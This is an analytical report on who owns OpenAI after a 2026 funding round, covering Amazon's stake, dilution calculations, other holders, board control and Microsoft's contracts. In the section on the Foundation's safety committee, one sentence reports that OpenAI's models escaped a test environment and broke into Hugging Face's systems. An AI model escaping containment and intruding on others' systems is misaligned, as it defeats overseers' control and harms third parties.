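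The best estimate of Amazon's stake at the end of July 2026 is therefore between 5.7% and 5.9%, based on the share count OpenAI uses for its valuations. With a broader count, the stake could be close to 5.5%. A stake of 5.0% would require about 215 million shares that don't appear in any published figure.

### How the stake grew with each payment

Amazon had paid only $15 billion when OpenAI announced the $852 billion valuation, so it did not yet own 5.87%. OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and much of it was still to come. Besides Amazon's remaining $35 billion, Nvidia and SoftBank were each due to pay $10 billion on 1 July and another $10 billion on 1 October, according to Axios. OpenAI had therefore received at most about $47 billion of the money when the round closed.

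There are two ways to calculate Amazon's percentage stake before the round was complete. The first divides Amazon's shares by the total for the completed round, which is simple but counts shares that other investors hadn't yet bought. The second divides them by the existing shares plus only the new shares that investors had paid for by each date.

For the second method, the table assumes that Nvidia and SoftBank each paid their first $10 billion at the closing and the later amounts on time, and that the smaller investors paid their whole $12 billion at the closing. It leaves out any shares OpenAI issued outside the round. The amounts for Amazon come from its filings, and everything else is a calculation.

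| Date in 2026 | Paid by Amazon | Paid by all investors | Stake, counting only paid-for new shares | Stake in the completed round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, 31 March | $15.0 billion | $47.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| End of June | $28.7 billion | $60.7 billion | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| End of July | $50.0 billion | $102.0 billion | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| After 1 October | $50.0 billion | $122.0 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% |

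Amazon's stake was probably at its highest when the Financial Times reported it as 5%. Nvidia and SoftBank still had a combined $20 billion to pay, so about 29 million Series C shares had not been issued, and Amazon held 6.0% of the shares that had been. Accounting for these outstanding payments therefore widens the gap between the calculated 6.0% and the reported 5%. The stake fell back to 5.9% in October, and any shares sold in the round reported in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce it again.

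Amazon's instalments don't match a 5% stake either. At the Series C price, 5% of the company after the completed round would cost $42.6 billion. Amazon had paid $28.7 billion by the end of June and the full $50 billion by the time the newspaper published its report.

### Checking a report of "X% for Y dollars"

Press reports about private companies often give a percentage and a price without explaining how they fit together. A few checks catch most of the errors:

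- See what the percentage is a percentage of. Parameter, a news site, wrote that three ARK funds each had an ownership position of approximately 3% in OpenAI. In fact, OpenAI shares made up about 3% of each fund's holdings, as Stocktwits correctly reported. The three funds together own about 0.03% of OpenAI.
- Divide the price by the post-money valuation of the round in which the buyer bought. Check whether that round grew after the first announcement, and don't use a valuation from a later one.
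- Find out how much the buyer has paid. A promise of $50 billion gave Amazon less than 2% of OpenAI in March.
- Work out the range that the rounding allows. For a $50 billion purchase, "5%" covers valuations about $200 billion apart.
- Look for a share price and a number of shares, preferably in a contract or a securities filing. For Amazon, these are more reliable than any percentage in the press.
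- Trace the percentage to whoever published it first, and treat all the articles that repeat it as one source.

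## Who owns the rest of OpenAI

OpenAI last published its ownership percentages in October 2025, four months before it announced the round in which Amazon invested. Microsoft then had about 27%, the OpenAI Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors 47%. Articles still quote these figures next to Amazon's 5%, although the sale of new shares to Amazon and others has made them out of date. Most of the current percentages can be worked out from the size of the round and what the holders have since disclosed.

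### Carrying the old percentages forward

The new investors agreed to put $122 billion into a company valued at $730 billion before their money arrived. That bought them 14.3% of the enlarged company, and the earlier owners were left with the other 85.7%, which is $730 billion divided by $852 billion. An earlier owner who neither bought nor sold has the same number of shares as before, so multiplying the old percentage by 0.857 gives the new one. If the owner also bought shares in the round, the purchase divided by $852 billion has to be added:

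new percentage = old percentage × (730 ÷ 852) + purchase ÷ $852 billion

The formula puts Ana's 10% stake at 10% × (100 ÷ 120), or 8.3%, after Ben's investment, the same answer as counting shares.

The table applies the formula to OpenAI. SoftBank was part of the 47% group in October, so the table subtracts its 11% from that group.

| Holder | Before the round | Times 0.857 | Added by purchases in the round | After the round |
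|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | amount not disclosed | 23.1%, plus any purchase |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | none reported | 22.3% |
| SoftBank | about 11% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 12.9% |
| Amazon | none reported | none | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.5% | about 3.5% |
| Employees and all other investors | about 36% | 30.8% | 1.4% | 32.3% |

The last row includes all $12 billion that did not come from Amazon, SoftBank or Nvidia. Microsoft contributed some of that money, and counting its part separately would move a small amount from the last row to the first.

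The formula gives wrong answers if the starting percentages leave out shares that OpenAI issued before the round. The main concern is SoftBank, which announced in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) that it had paid OpenAI $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after the October percentages. At the March 2025 price of $306.86 a share, that would have bought about 73 million shares, or 7% of the company. If the October percentages had left them out, Microsoft's 27% would have shrunk to about 25% by the end of December and to 21.5% after the 2026 round.

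The October count probably included them. SoftBank had committed to the purchase in March 2025, and OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in late 2025 implies almost the same number of shares as its pre-money valuation in February. Microsoft also still put its stake at about 27% at the end of December, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026 January 2026* (2026), but this is weaker evidence because Microsoft seems to have kept repeating the figure after it was out of date.

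Two smaller uncertainties remain. Microsoft's 27% is rounded, so its stake after the funding round could be from 22.7% to 23.6%. OpenAI also keeps issuing shares to its staff. If that added 3% to the total number of shares between March and the end of July, as it might have at the earlier pace, Microsoft would own 22.5% and the Foundation 21.6%.

### Microsoft's 27%

Microsoft's reports appear to contradict the 23%. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI on an as-converted basis at the end of March 2026, according to a bubbles.town summary of its quarterly report. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, an article about Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, also puts the current stake at 27% and values it at $135 billion.

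The 27% figure and the $135 billion value most likely both date from the recapitalization, since $135 billion is 27% of $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation in October 2025. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 27% stake would be worth $230 billion.

To keep its 27% stake, Microsoft would have had to buy 27% of the new $122 billion round, or about $33 billion. In February, people familiar with the talks expected it to be one of the main investors, according to Yahoo! Finance Canada's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round*. In March, before it was clear whether Microsoft would invest at all, Siegler estimated that its stake would fall to about 23% without a large purchase.

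Microsoft was one of many investors that contributed the $12 billion not supplied by Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia. Individuals contributed about $3 billion of that. Even if Microsoft had provided all the remaining $9 billion, its stake would have been 24.2%.

Microsoft's purchase was probably much smaller. Microsoft reports how much of its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI it has paid. That amount was $11.6 billion at the end of September 2025, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, and has since risen by only about $0.1 billion a quarter, to $11.9 billion in June 2026. The total commitment stayed at $13 billion. A purchase of several billion dollars should have raised both numbers, unless Microsoft reports its new shares elsewhere.

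Microsoft's annual report shows that the private-company investments it carries at cost, with occasional adjustments, grew from $2.9 billion to $12.4 billion during the year. Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, according to Siegler, and recorded $4.4 billion of unrealized gains on equity investments it still held. If most of both amounts belong in this category, they explain nearly all the growth, so little of it could have come from buying OpenAI shares.

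Investors had paid for about $61 billion of the new shares by the end of June. Counting only those new shares, Microsoft's stake was about 25%, so late payments by other investors don't explain the 27% figure either.

The annual report also includes a $6.5 billion net gain from OpenAI, which Microsoft attributes mainly to a "dilution gain" from the recapitalization. Microsoft uses the equity method, an accounting rule under which it carries its investment at roughly its share of OpenAI's net assets (what the company owns minus what it owes), not at market value. Under this method, an investor can record a gain even when its percentage falls. Suppose an investor owns 27% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, so its share is $2.7 billion. The company then sells new shares for $20 billion, and the investor's stake falls to 25%. Net assets are now $30 billion, and the investor's share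 is $7.5 billion. The investor records a gain of $4.8 billion, although it sold nothing.

bubbles.town explains the gain differently, as Microsoft booking the rise in OpenAI's valuation. That can't be right, because all of Microsoft's equity-method investments together were on its books at only $12.0 billion in June 2026, while its OpenAI shares alone were worth about $197 billion at the Series C price. For the same reason, nobody can work out Microsoft's percentage by dividing the value in its accounts by OpenAI's valuation.

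### SoftBank and Nvidia

SoftBank's stake is the easiest to check because SoftBank publishes percentages. It held about 11% after the December 2025 payment. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The formula gives 12.9%. Since the 11% is rounded, the starting stake could have been anywhere from 10.5% to 11.5%, which gives a range of 12.5% to 13.4%, all of which rounds to 13%.

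The 13% is SoftBank's stake once it has paid for everything. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that it invested the first $10 billion on 1 April, and its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that it invested the second on 1 July. The last $10 billion was due on 1 October. In August, SoftBank had therefore paid $54.6 billion and owned about 12.1% of the shares OpenAI had issued by then.

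SoftBank borrowed the money for both payments under a bridge facility, a short-term loan that a borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. It therefore has more reason than Amazon to want OpenAI to list soon, because listed shares are easier to sell or borrow against than private ones.

Nvidia's $30 billion buys 3.5% of OpenAI. Nvidia had also taken part in the October 2024 round, which valued the company at $157 billion. Early press reports put that investment at about $100 million, or less than 0.1% of OpenAI, according to Siegler. He estimates Nvidia's total stake at around 4%, which is reasonable as a rounded figure because the calculated total is just under 3.6%. In 2025 Nvidia had announced that it intended to invest far more, up to $100 billion over time, which Siegler thinks could eventually have bought up to 15%.

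Nvidia was due to pay in the same three instalments as SoftBank. If it paid on time, it held about 2.4% of the issued shares in August and received its remaining shares in October.

### The Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation has not reported buying or selling any shares since October 2025, so dilution has reduced its stake from 26% to about 22.3%. OpenAI still lists the stake as 26% on its website, but states that this figure applies "as of the closing of the recapitalization".

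The Foundation's tax return for 2025 contains a newer valuation. The New York Times obtained the return and reported on it in early December 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion was rights to receive more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

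The $140.2 billion is higher than the $130 billion that OpenAI announced in October, although the Foundation had the same shares. Dividing it by 26% gives a valuation of $539 billion, or about $508 a share. OpenAI's shares sold for about $471 in late 2025 and $687.69 in February 2026, so the price implied by the tax return is between the two. The Foundation may have relied on an appraiser who saw that investors would soon pay more, but the press accounts of the return do not explain the choice. It is less likely that the Foundation had a larger stake, because $140.2 billion would be 28% of OpenAI at a $500 billion valuation, and no other source reports a stake that large.

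The return can't confirm the 22.3% figure because it describes the Foundation's position two months before Amazon's first agreement. At the Series C price, the Foundation's 276 million shares were worth about $190 billion, not counting the warrant.

Almost all this wealth is in a single private company. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organizations. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. Some analysts call the stake a "stranded asset" that the Foundation can neither sell nor borrow against, according to Wallstreetcn's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* (2026). But a Foundation spokesperson has said it will use its holdings to support its mission, which would be difficult if it could never sell any. To raise the $1 billion for its approved grants, the Foundation would need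 to sell only about 1.5 million shares at the Series C price, or 0.1% of OpenAI.

### What would trigger the warrant

The Foundation's right to more shares depends on OpenAI's share price rising more than tenfold after 15 years. If the starting point is the late-2025 price of about $471, the price would have to pass about $4,710 by October 2040, which would take average growth of 16.6% a year. The Series C price is already well above $471, so the required growth from there is about 14% a year.

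OpenAI has 1.239 billion shares after the 2026 round, so a price of $4,710 would value the company at $5.8 trillion. OpenAI has not made clear whether the price must be above that mark on a particular day in 2040 or over a longer period, which could matter a great deal for a volatile stock.

It has also not published the formula for the number of shares, so the number in this example is invented. Suppose OpenAI still has 1.239 billion shares in 2040, they trade at $6,000, and the warrant gives the Foundation 100 million new shares for free. The total rises to 1.339 billion, and the percentages change as follows.

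| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 276 million | 22.3% | 376 million | 28.1% |
| Microsoft | 287 million | 23.1% | 287 million | 21.4% |
| Amazon | 72.7 million | 5.9% | 72.7 million | 5.4% |

This kind of dilution is worse for the other owners than a funding round, which brings money into the company. The Foundation would pay nothing in this example, so the company would still be worth $7.4 trillion but would have more shares, each worth about $5,550 instead of $6,000. Amazon would lose about $33 billion and the Foundation would gain about $430 billion. In practice, investors would expect the dilution, and the share price would probably reflect some of the loss years earlier.

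The $26.8 billion in the tax return is the first published value for these rights. It equals about 5% of OpenAI at the valuation the Foundation used, which is a lot for a warrant that pays nothing unless OpenAI's shares rise tenfold. If the warrant had a one-in-five chance of paying off and future money were discounted by 10% a year, a value of $26.8 billion would imply a payout of about $550 billion. Those two assumptions are arbitrary, but the result is consistent with the report that the Foundation might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

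### Employees, founders and Sam Altman

OpenAI has never said how much of the company its employees own. The only figure for all current and former employees, about 20%, comes from an unofficial shareholder list that began circulating online in early April 2026. If that figure predates the round, as some others on the list seem to, their share would now be about 17%.

Greg Brockman owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever owns about 0.8%. If the employees' 20% includes both stakes, everyone else who has worked at OpenAI shares roughly 16%.

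Employees' holdings also shrink when they sell. In October 2025, OpenAI let staff sell up to $10.3 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, and they sold about $6.6 billion, according to *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), a website about OpenAI's ownership. These sales moved about 1.3% of the company from employees to investors without changing anyone else's percentage.

Altman has no shares, and the unofficial list also shows him at 0%. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for him, but he received nothing in the recapitalization, according to *The $852B Cap Table Mess*. The website adds that his entry on the list is marked "TBD/Pending", which could mean that a grant is still under discussion or that whoever compiled the list did not know.

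For Altman to end up with 7%, OpenAI would have to issue him about 93 million new shares, more than Amazon bought with its $50 billion. This would dilute the other owners, with Amazon's stake falling from 5.9% to 5.5%.

### The unofficial shareholder list

The list gives stakes with decimals for nearly every shareholder, but its largest entries don't match the disclosed figures. Wallstreetcn calls it a suspected leak and reports that the website Celebrity Net Worth thought it looked authentic.

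The list gives Microsoft 26.79% and the Foundation 25.8% at a valuation of $852 billion. Rounded to whole numbers, these are the October percentages, 27% and 26%. For the Foundation to have 25.8% after the round without buying anything, it would have needed 30.1% before it. Whoever made the list probably took the older holders' percentages from before the round and put them next to those of the new investors. (If they are the exact October figures, Microsoft and the Foundation now have 22.95% and 22.1%.)

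SoftBank's entry, 11.66%, is also below the 13% that SoftBank expects. Wallstreetcn describes Nvidia's investment as a slight loss, with shares that cost $30.1 billion now worth $29.6 billion. But at the round's price, shares bought in the round are worth exactly what Nvidia paid, so the reported loss must come from an error or a different count of the total.

Wallstreetcn's version of the list gives Amazon 4.66%, while *The $852B Cap Table Mess* gives it 5.88%. The Financial Times's figure of about 5% could be 4.66% rounded up, though there is no evidence that the newspaper used that version of the list. At a valuation of $852 billion, 4.66% of OpenAI is worth $39.7 billion, about $10 billion less than Amazon paid.

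The entries for smaller investors are harder to check. The table shows those for which the two accounts give a percentage or enough information to work one out.

| Investor | Stake on the unofficial list | Value at $852 billion (calculated) | Reported money invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm | 1.98% | $16.9 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture firm | 0.79% | $6.7 billion | about $2.5 billion |
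| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor | 0.69% | $5.9 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Khosla Ventures, an early backer | about 0.2% (calculated) | $1.5 billion | about $50 million |
| Sound Ventures, co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher | 0.15% | $1.3 billion | about $30 million |

If these percentages also date from before the round, each is about a sixth too high, and Thrive's stake would be 1.7%. It may have fallen further since April. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* that the firm was selling part of its stake in August 2026.

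At least one entry on the website *The $852B Cap Table Mess* is wrong. It describes Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel as angel investors who put in about $10 million in 2015 and have made 140 times their money. But OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell in 2015, as the same website explains. Any stake the two men own in OpenAI must come from a later investment.

### Ownership in August 2026

The percentages below count all shares sold in the 2026 round, including $20 billion of shares that SoftBank and Nvidia had not yet paid for in August. They leave out the Foundation's warrant and any shares that OpenAI issued to employees after March.

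| Holder | Percentage | Basis of the count | Source | Money invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.1% | As-converted diluted count of October 2025, carried forward; excludes any 2026 purchase | Calculated from Microsoft's disclosed 27% | $13 billion committed, $11.9 billion paid by June |
| OpenAI Foundation | 22.3% | October 2025 count, carried forward | Calculated from OpenAI's disclosed 26% | None; received shares for its earlier claim on profits |
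| SoftBank | 12.9% | December 2025 stake, carried forward, plus the 2026 purchase | Calculated; SoftBank discloses about 13% | $64.6 billion, of which $54.6 billion paid by August |
| Amazon | 5.9% | Its shares divided by the total after the round | Calculated from disclosed shares; the press reports about 5% | $50 billion, all paid |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | 2026 purchase divided by the post-money valuation | Calculated from the announced amount | About $30.1 billion, of which $20.1 billion due by August |
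| Current and former employees | 17% to 20% | Unclear | Unofficial list | Not disclosed |
| Other investors | 12% to 15% | Whatever is left | Calculated | Not disclosed |

The five named holders together own 67.7% of OpenAI, which leaves 32.3% for employees and other investors. The 32.3% total is firm, but how it divides between the last two rows depends on the unofficial list.

The smaller investors on the list account for about 3.8 percentage points of the "other investors" row, and the $12 billion from the rest of the 2026 round bought another 1.4. SoftBank committed up to $40 billion in March 2025 and invested $30 billion of that itself. Its co-investors presumably supplied the other $10 billion, which at that round's price bought about 2.6% of today's company. That leaves roughly 4.5 to 7 points, worth about $40 billion to $60 billion, without a known owner. The gap is larger if firms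 such as Thrive or MGX took part in those two rounds, because this sum would then count their shares twice. Some of it may belong to Oracle, a software company that also rents computing power to OpenAI, since Siegler writes that it owns some shares too.

The percentages that the holders themselves last gave add up to more than those in the table. Microsoft's 27%, the Foundation's 26% and SoftBank's 13%, together with 5.9% for Amazon and 3.5% for Nvidia, come to 75.4%. That would leave 24.6% for everyone else, about 7.7 points, or $65 billion, less than in the table. The difference arises because the sum combines two percentages from before the round with three from after it, not because OpenAI's employees and smaller investors lost shares.

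Amazon is the fourth-largest single owner, behind Microsoft, the Foundation and SoftBank. It ranks fourth whether its stake is 5.0% or 5.9%, because SoftBank has more than twice as much and nobody below Amazon is known to have more than about 3.6%. An unknown investor would need shares worth more than $50 billion to rank above Amazon, which would be nearly all of the shares not accounted for. Employees as a group own more than Amazon, but they do not hold their shares jointly.

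The fifth-largest shareholder was less clear in August. Nvidia had bought 3.5%, but its last payment was still to come, so it probably held only about 2.4% of the issued shares. Brockman held about 3.6% of the issued shares if he had not sold any since the spring.

Amazon also paid about $8.5 billion for each percentage point of OpenAI, far more than SoftBank (about $5 billion) or Microsoft (about $0.5 billion), which both own larger stakes. It invested about four times as much cash as Microsoft but owns about a quarter as much of the company. Microsoft invested when OpenAI was worth a small fraction of its 2026 valuation, and SoftBank committed to almost half its investment in March 2025, when the valuation was $300 billion.

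## What each holding allows its owner to do

The size of an owner's stake in OpenAI determines its claim on the company's value but does not reliably show how much control it has. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own a little over a fifth of OpenAI, but only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it would keep that power even if its stake shrank to 1%. Microsoft's most valuable rights come from contracts and also do not depend on how many shares it owns.

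### How the Foundation chooses the board

The Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors because it is the only holder of Class N common stock, whereas at most companies anyone with more than half the shareholder votes can choose the whole board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. The memorandum sets no minimum percentage for the Foundation's holding, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up.

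The sale of 177 million Series C shares to Amazon and others therefore did not change who can appoint directors. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors, change its mission, or sell the company.

As an exception, OpenAI may authorize more Class B common stock, and may issue it to pay for acquisitions, without the Foundation's approval. This exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote on directors, so they probably have one. They may vote only on removing directors, since the Foundation alone appoints them.

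Other shareholders do have a limited power to remove directors. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation allows a two-thirds vote of the shareholders to dismiss a director, according to Not For Private Gain, the group that campaigned against the restructuring. The other shareholders cannot dismiss more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

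Dilution slightly weakens the Foundation's ability to protect a director with its ordinary votes. Suppose that every share has one vote and that dismissing a director takes two-thirds of all shares. When the Foundation owned 26%, the other owners needed 90% of their own shares to dismiss a director it supported. At 22.3% they need 86%, and at 15% they would need 78%. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia together have about 45% of all shares, so they would still need about two-thirds of the shares held by employees and smaller investors. If they succeeded, they could remove three of the nine directors in a year but could not appoint any.

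### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the Foundation's control a condition of allowing the recapitalization. They also required the directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On other matters, such as prices or acquisitions, the directors can weigh profit against the mission.

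OpenAI needs approval from the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee for its actions on safety and security. The committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. No investor has disclosed a comparable veto, and an investor with a large stake could lose a lot of money from a delayed release without a say in it.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or weakening its Class N rights. The attorney general may hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto over the plan, but 21 days is enough time to go to court.

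### Whether the Foundation is independent

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company the Foundation is supposed to control. In June 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, all of whom except the computer scientist Zico Kolter sat on both boards. The Foundation later added David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, to both boards. According to the Foundation, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also joined its own board and the safety committee, but is only a non-voting observer at the company. If nobody has left since June, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

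Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year of the recapitalization, at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California's attorney general may well accept him anyway, since a newcomer is probably more independent than a director who has just stepped down from the company's board.

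When the same people sit on both boards, the power to appoint and remove directors protects them from outsiders. Not For Private Gain argues that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. The Foundation's warrant may also conflict with its mission, because it pays off only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, which could reward speed when caution would serve the public better.

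Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in 2025, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence has since come from Kolter, who testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in its September update but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

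The same update raises doubts about whether the committee can oversee the company adequately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not public whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that staff had been hired to help them. The Foundation has the legal power to overrule OpenAI's managers and has used it at least twice, but it relies heavily on those managers for the information it needs to decide when to do so.

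### Microsoft's contracts after April 2026

Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. After the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft took an observer's seat, which allowed it to attend meetings and read the papers but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators in several countries were examining the partnership.

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI give it much more than its stake does. Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April but left out two figures that appear in press reports. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. The Standard's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion* says that The Information reported a $38 billion cap on the total, but that Reuters could not verify this.

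| Right or commitment | Terms since April 2026 | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Non-exclusive, so OpenAI may license others too | 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue (press), up to a total of $38 billion (press, unconfirmed) | 2030, or earlier if payments reach the cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | None | Ended in April 2026 |
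| Release of OpenAI's products on Azure | Azure gets them first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them | Not stated |
| OpenAI's purchases from Azure | $250 billion, promised in October 2025 | Not disclosed |

The April announcement does not mention the $250 billion commitment, but Particle News' *OpenAI-Microsoft deal caps revenue share at $38 billion* describes it as still in force.

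If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, it would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. With revenue of $60 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $12 billion a year and reach the cap in a little over three years. It is unclear whether the cap includes payments OpenAI made before April. If the reported cap is right, Microsoft could receive about three times the $11.9 billion it had invested by June 2026 without selling a share.

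These payments also give Microsoft different interests from the other owners. For each dollar OpenAI pays in revenue share, Microsoft receives the whole dollar and loses about 23 cents through its shares, while Amazon loses about 6 cents and receives nothing. A cap on the payments therefore benefits every other shareholder, which is consistent with The Information's report that it could help OpenAI make its case to investors before a listing.

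Microsoft gave up some leverage in return for more certainty. Under earlier terms, the payments could have stopped once OpenAI achieved AGI. They now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, interprets as the end of the AGI clause.

### SoftBank and Nvidia

Neither SoftBank nor Nvidia has disclosed a board seat, a veto or a right to information at OpenAI, and no employee of either is among the known directors. They probably have some undisclosed rights, because investors who put billions of dollars into a private company normally receive regular financial reports, and holders of preferred stock often have a collective veto over steps that would harm them. OpenAI has not published the shareholder agreements that would set out such rights.

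SoftBank had its greatest known influence over OpenAI after it had promised money but before it paid. It reportedly made $22.5 billion conditional on OpenAI's recapitalization, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to complete the recapitalization. SoftBank lost that leverage when it paid in December 2025. Nvidia's lasting influence comes from its chips, which OpenAI needs regardless of who owns its shares.

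### Amazon's votes in OpenAI

Amazon has not disclosed whether its Series C shares carry voting rights. Its February filing describes them only as "Series C Preferred Stock". Amazon has no publicly known board or observer seat, and none of OpenAI's known directors works at Amazon.

In its first-quarter report, Amazon describes its preferred shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, as "nonvoting", as Calcbench noted, but does not use that word for its OpenAI shares. Under Delaware law, each share has one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. This suggests that Series C has ordinary votes, though the omission of one word is thin evidence. Even if it does, Amazon would have about 6% of the votes on matters such as mergers and the removal of directors, and no part in appointing directors.

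Amazon has a stronger position within its own series, Series C. Under Delaware law, if an amendment to the certificate would harm the rights of one series but not those of other preferred shares, a majority of that series must approve it in a separate vote. Holders can take part even if their stock is otherwise nonvoting. Amazon owns 41% of Series C, and SoftBank and Nvidia will each own 24.6% once they have paid in full. Amazon could not block such an amendment alone, but it could with either of them. SoftBank and Nvidia together would hold 49.2%, just short of a majority. The vote protects the terms of Amazon's investment but gives it no say in how OpenAI runs its business.

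Amazon also states that it does not consolidate OpenAI (include OpenAI's revenue, assets and debts in its own accounts) because it is not the "primary beneficiary". Under US accounting rules, a company's primary beneficiary has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to its results and a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. With $50 billion at stake, Amazon could well have such a share, so it most likely lacks the power. The statement is good evidence that Amazon does not control OpenAI, but it does not rule out votes, an observer's seat or a veto over particular decisions, because an investor can have all of these without directing the company.

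Like SoftBank, Amazon seems to have had the most influence before it paid. It had not yet paid $35 billion of its investment, which gave OpenAI a good reason to settle its dispute with Microsoft quickly.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon owns a larger part of Anthropic than of OpenAI and paid much less for it. It first lent Anthropic $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares, and converted some of them in early 2026. It then bought $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

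Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $50 billion | about $18 billion |
| Amazon's stake | about 5.9% before the November 2026 round (calculated) | 14.6% (Anthropic's prospectus) |
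| Kind of shares | Series C preferred stock | Class N common stock, plus unconverted notes |
| Votes | Not disclosed | None, except where the law requires them |
| Cloud spending promised to Amazon | $138 billion, partly dependent on chip performance | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, regardless of use |

The two percentages in the table use different share counts. Fortune valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which makes Amazon's $161 billion holding 10.7% of the company. The 14.6% must be a percentage of the shares Anthropic has issued, while the valuation presumably also counts options and similar rights, as OpenAI's does. Measured the same way, Amazon's share of Anthropic is nearly twice its share of OpenAI.

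Amazon could still increase its stake in Anthropic by converting its remaining notes, but it can do so only while it owns no more than 12% of the company, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. If it converted them all, it would own 23.6%, and the additional shares would be worth $128 billion at the listing price. Lichtenberg does not explain why Amazon kept the limit. One possible reason is that a stake of almost a quarter would attract more attention from regulators, even without votes.

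OpenAI and Anthropic both have stock called Class N, but OpenAI's lets its holders appoint the whole board, while Anthropic's carries almost no votes.

### Can a supplier have influence without votes?

Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, sells computing power to both, and sells its own AI models, called Nova. Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in both companies. Regulators and critics have argued since 2023 that such investors can influence an AI developer without a board seat, and the companies have denied it.

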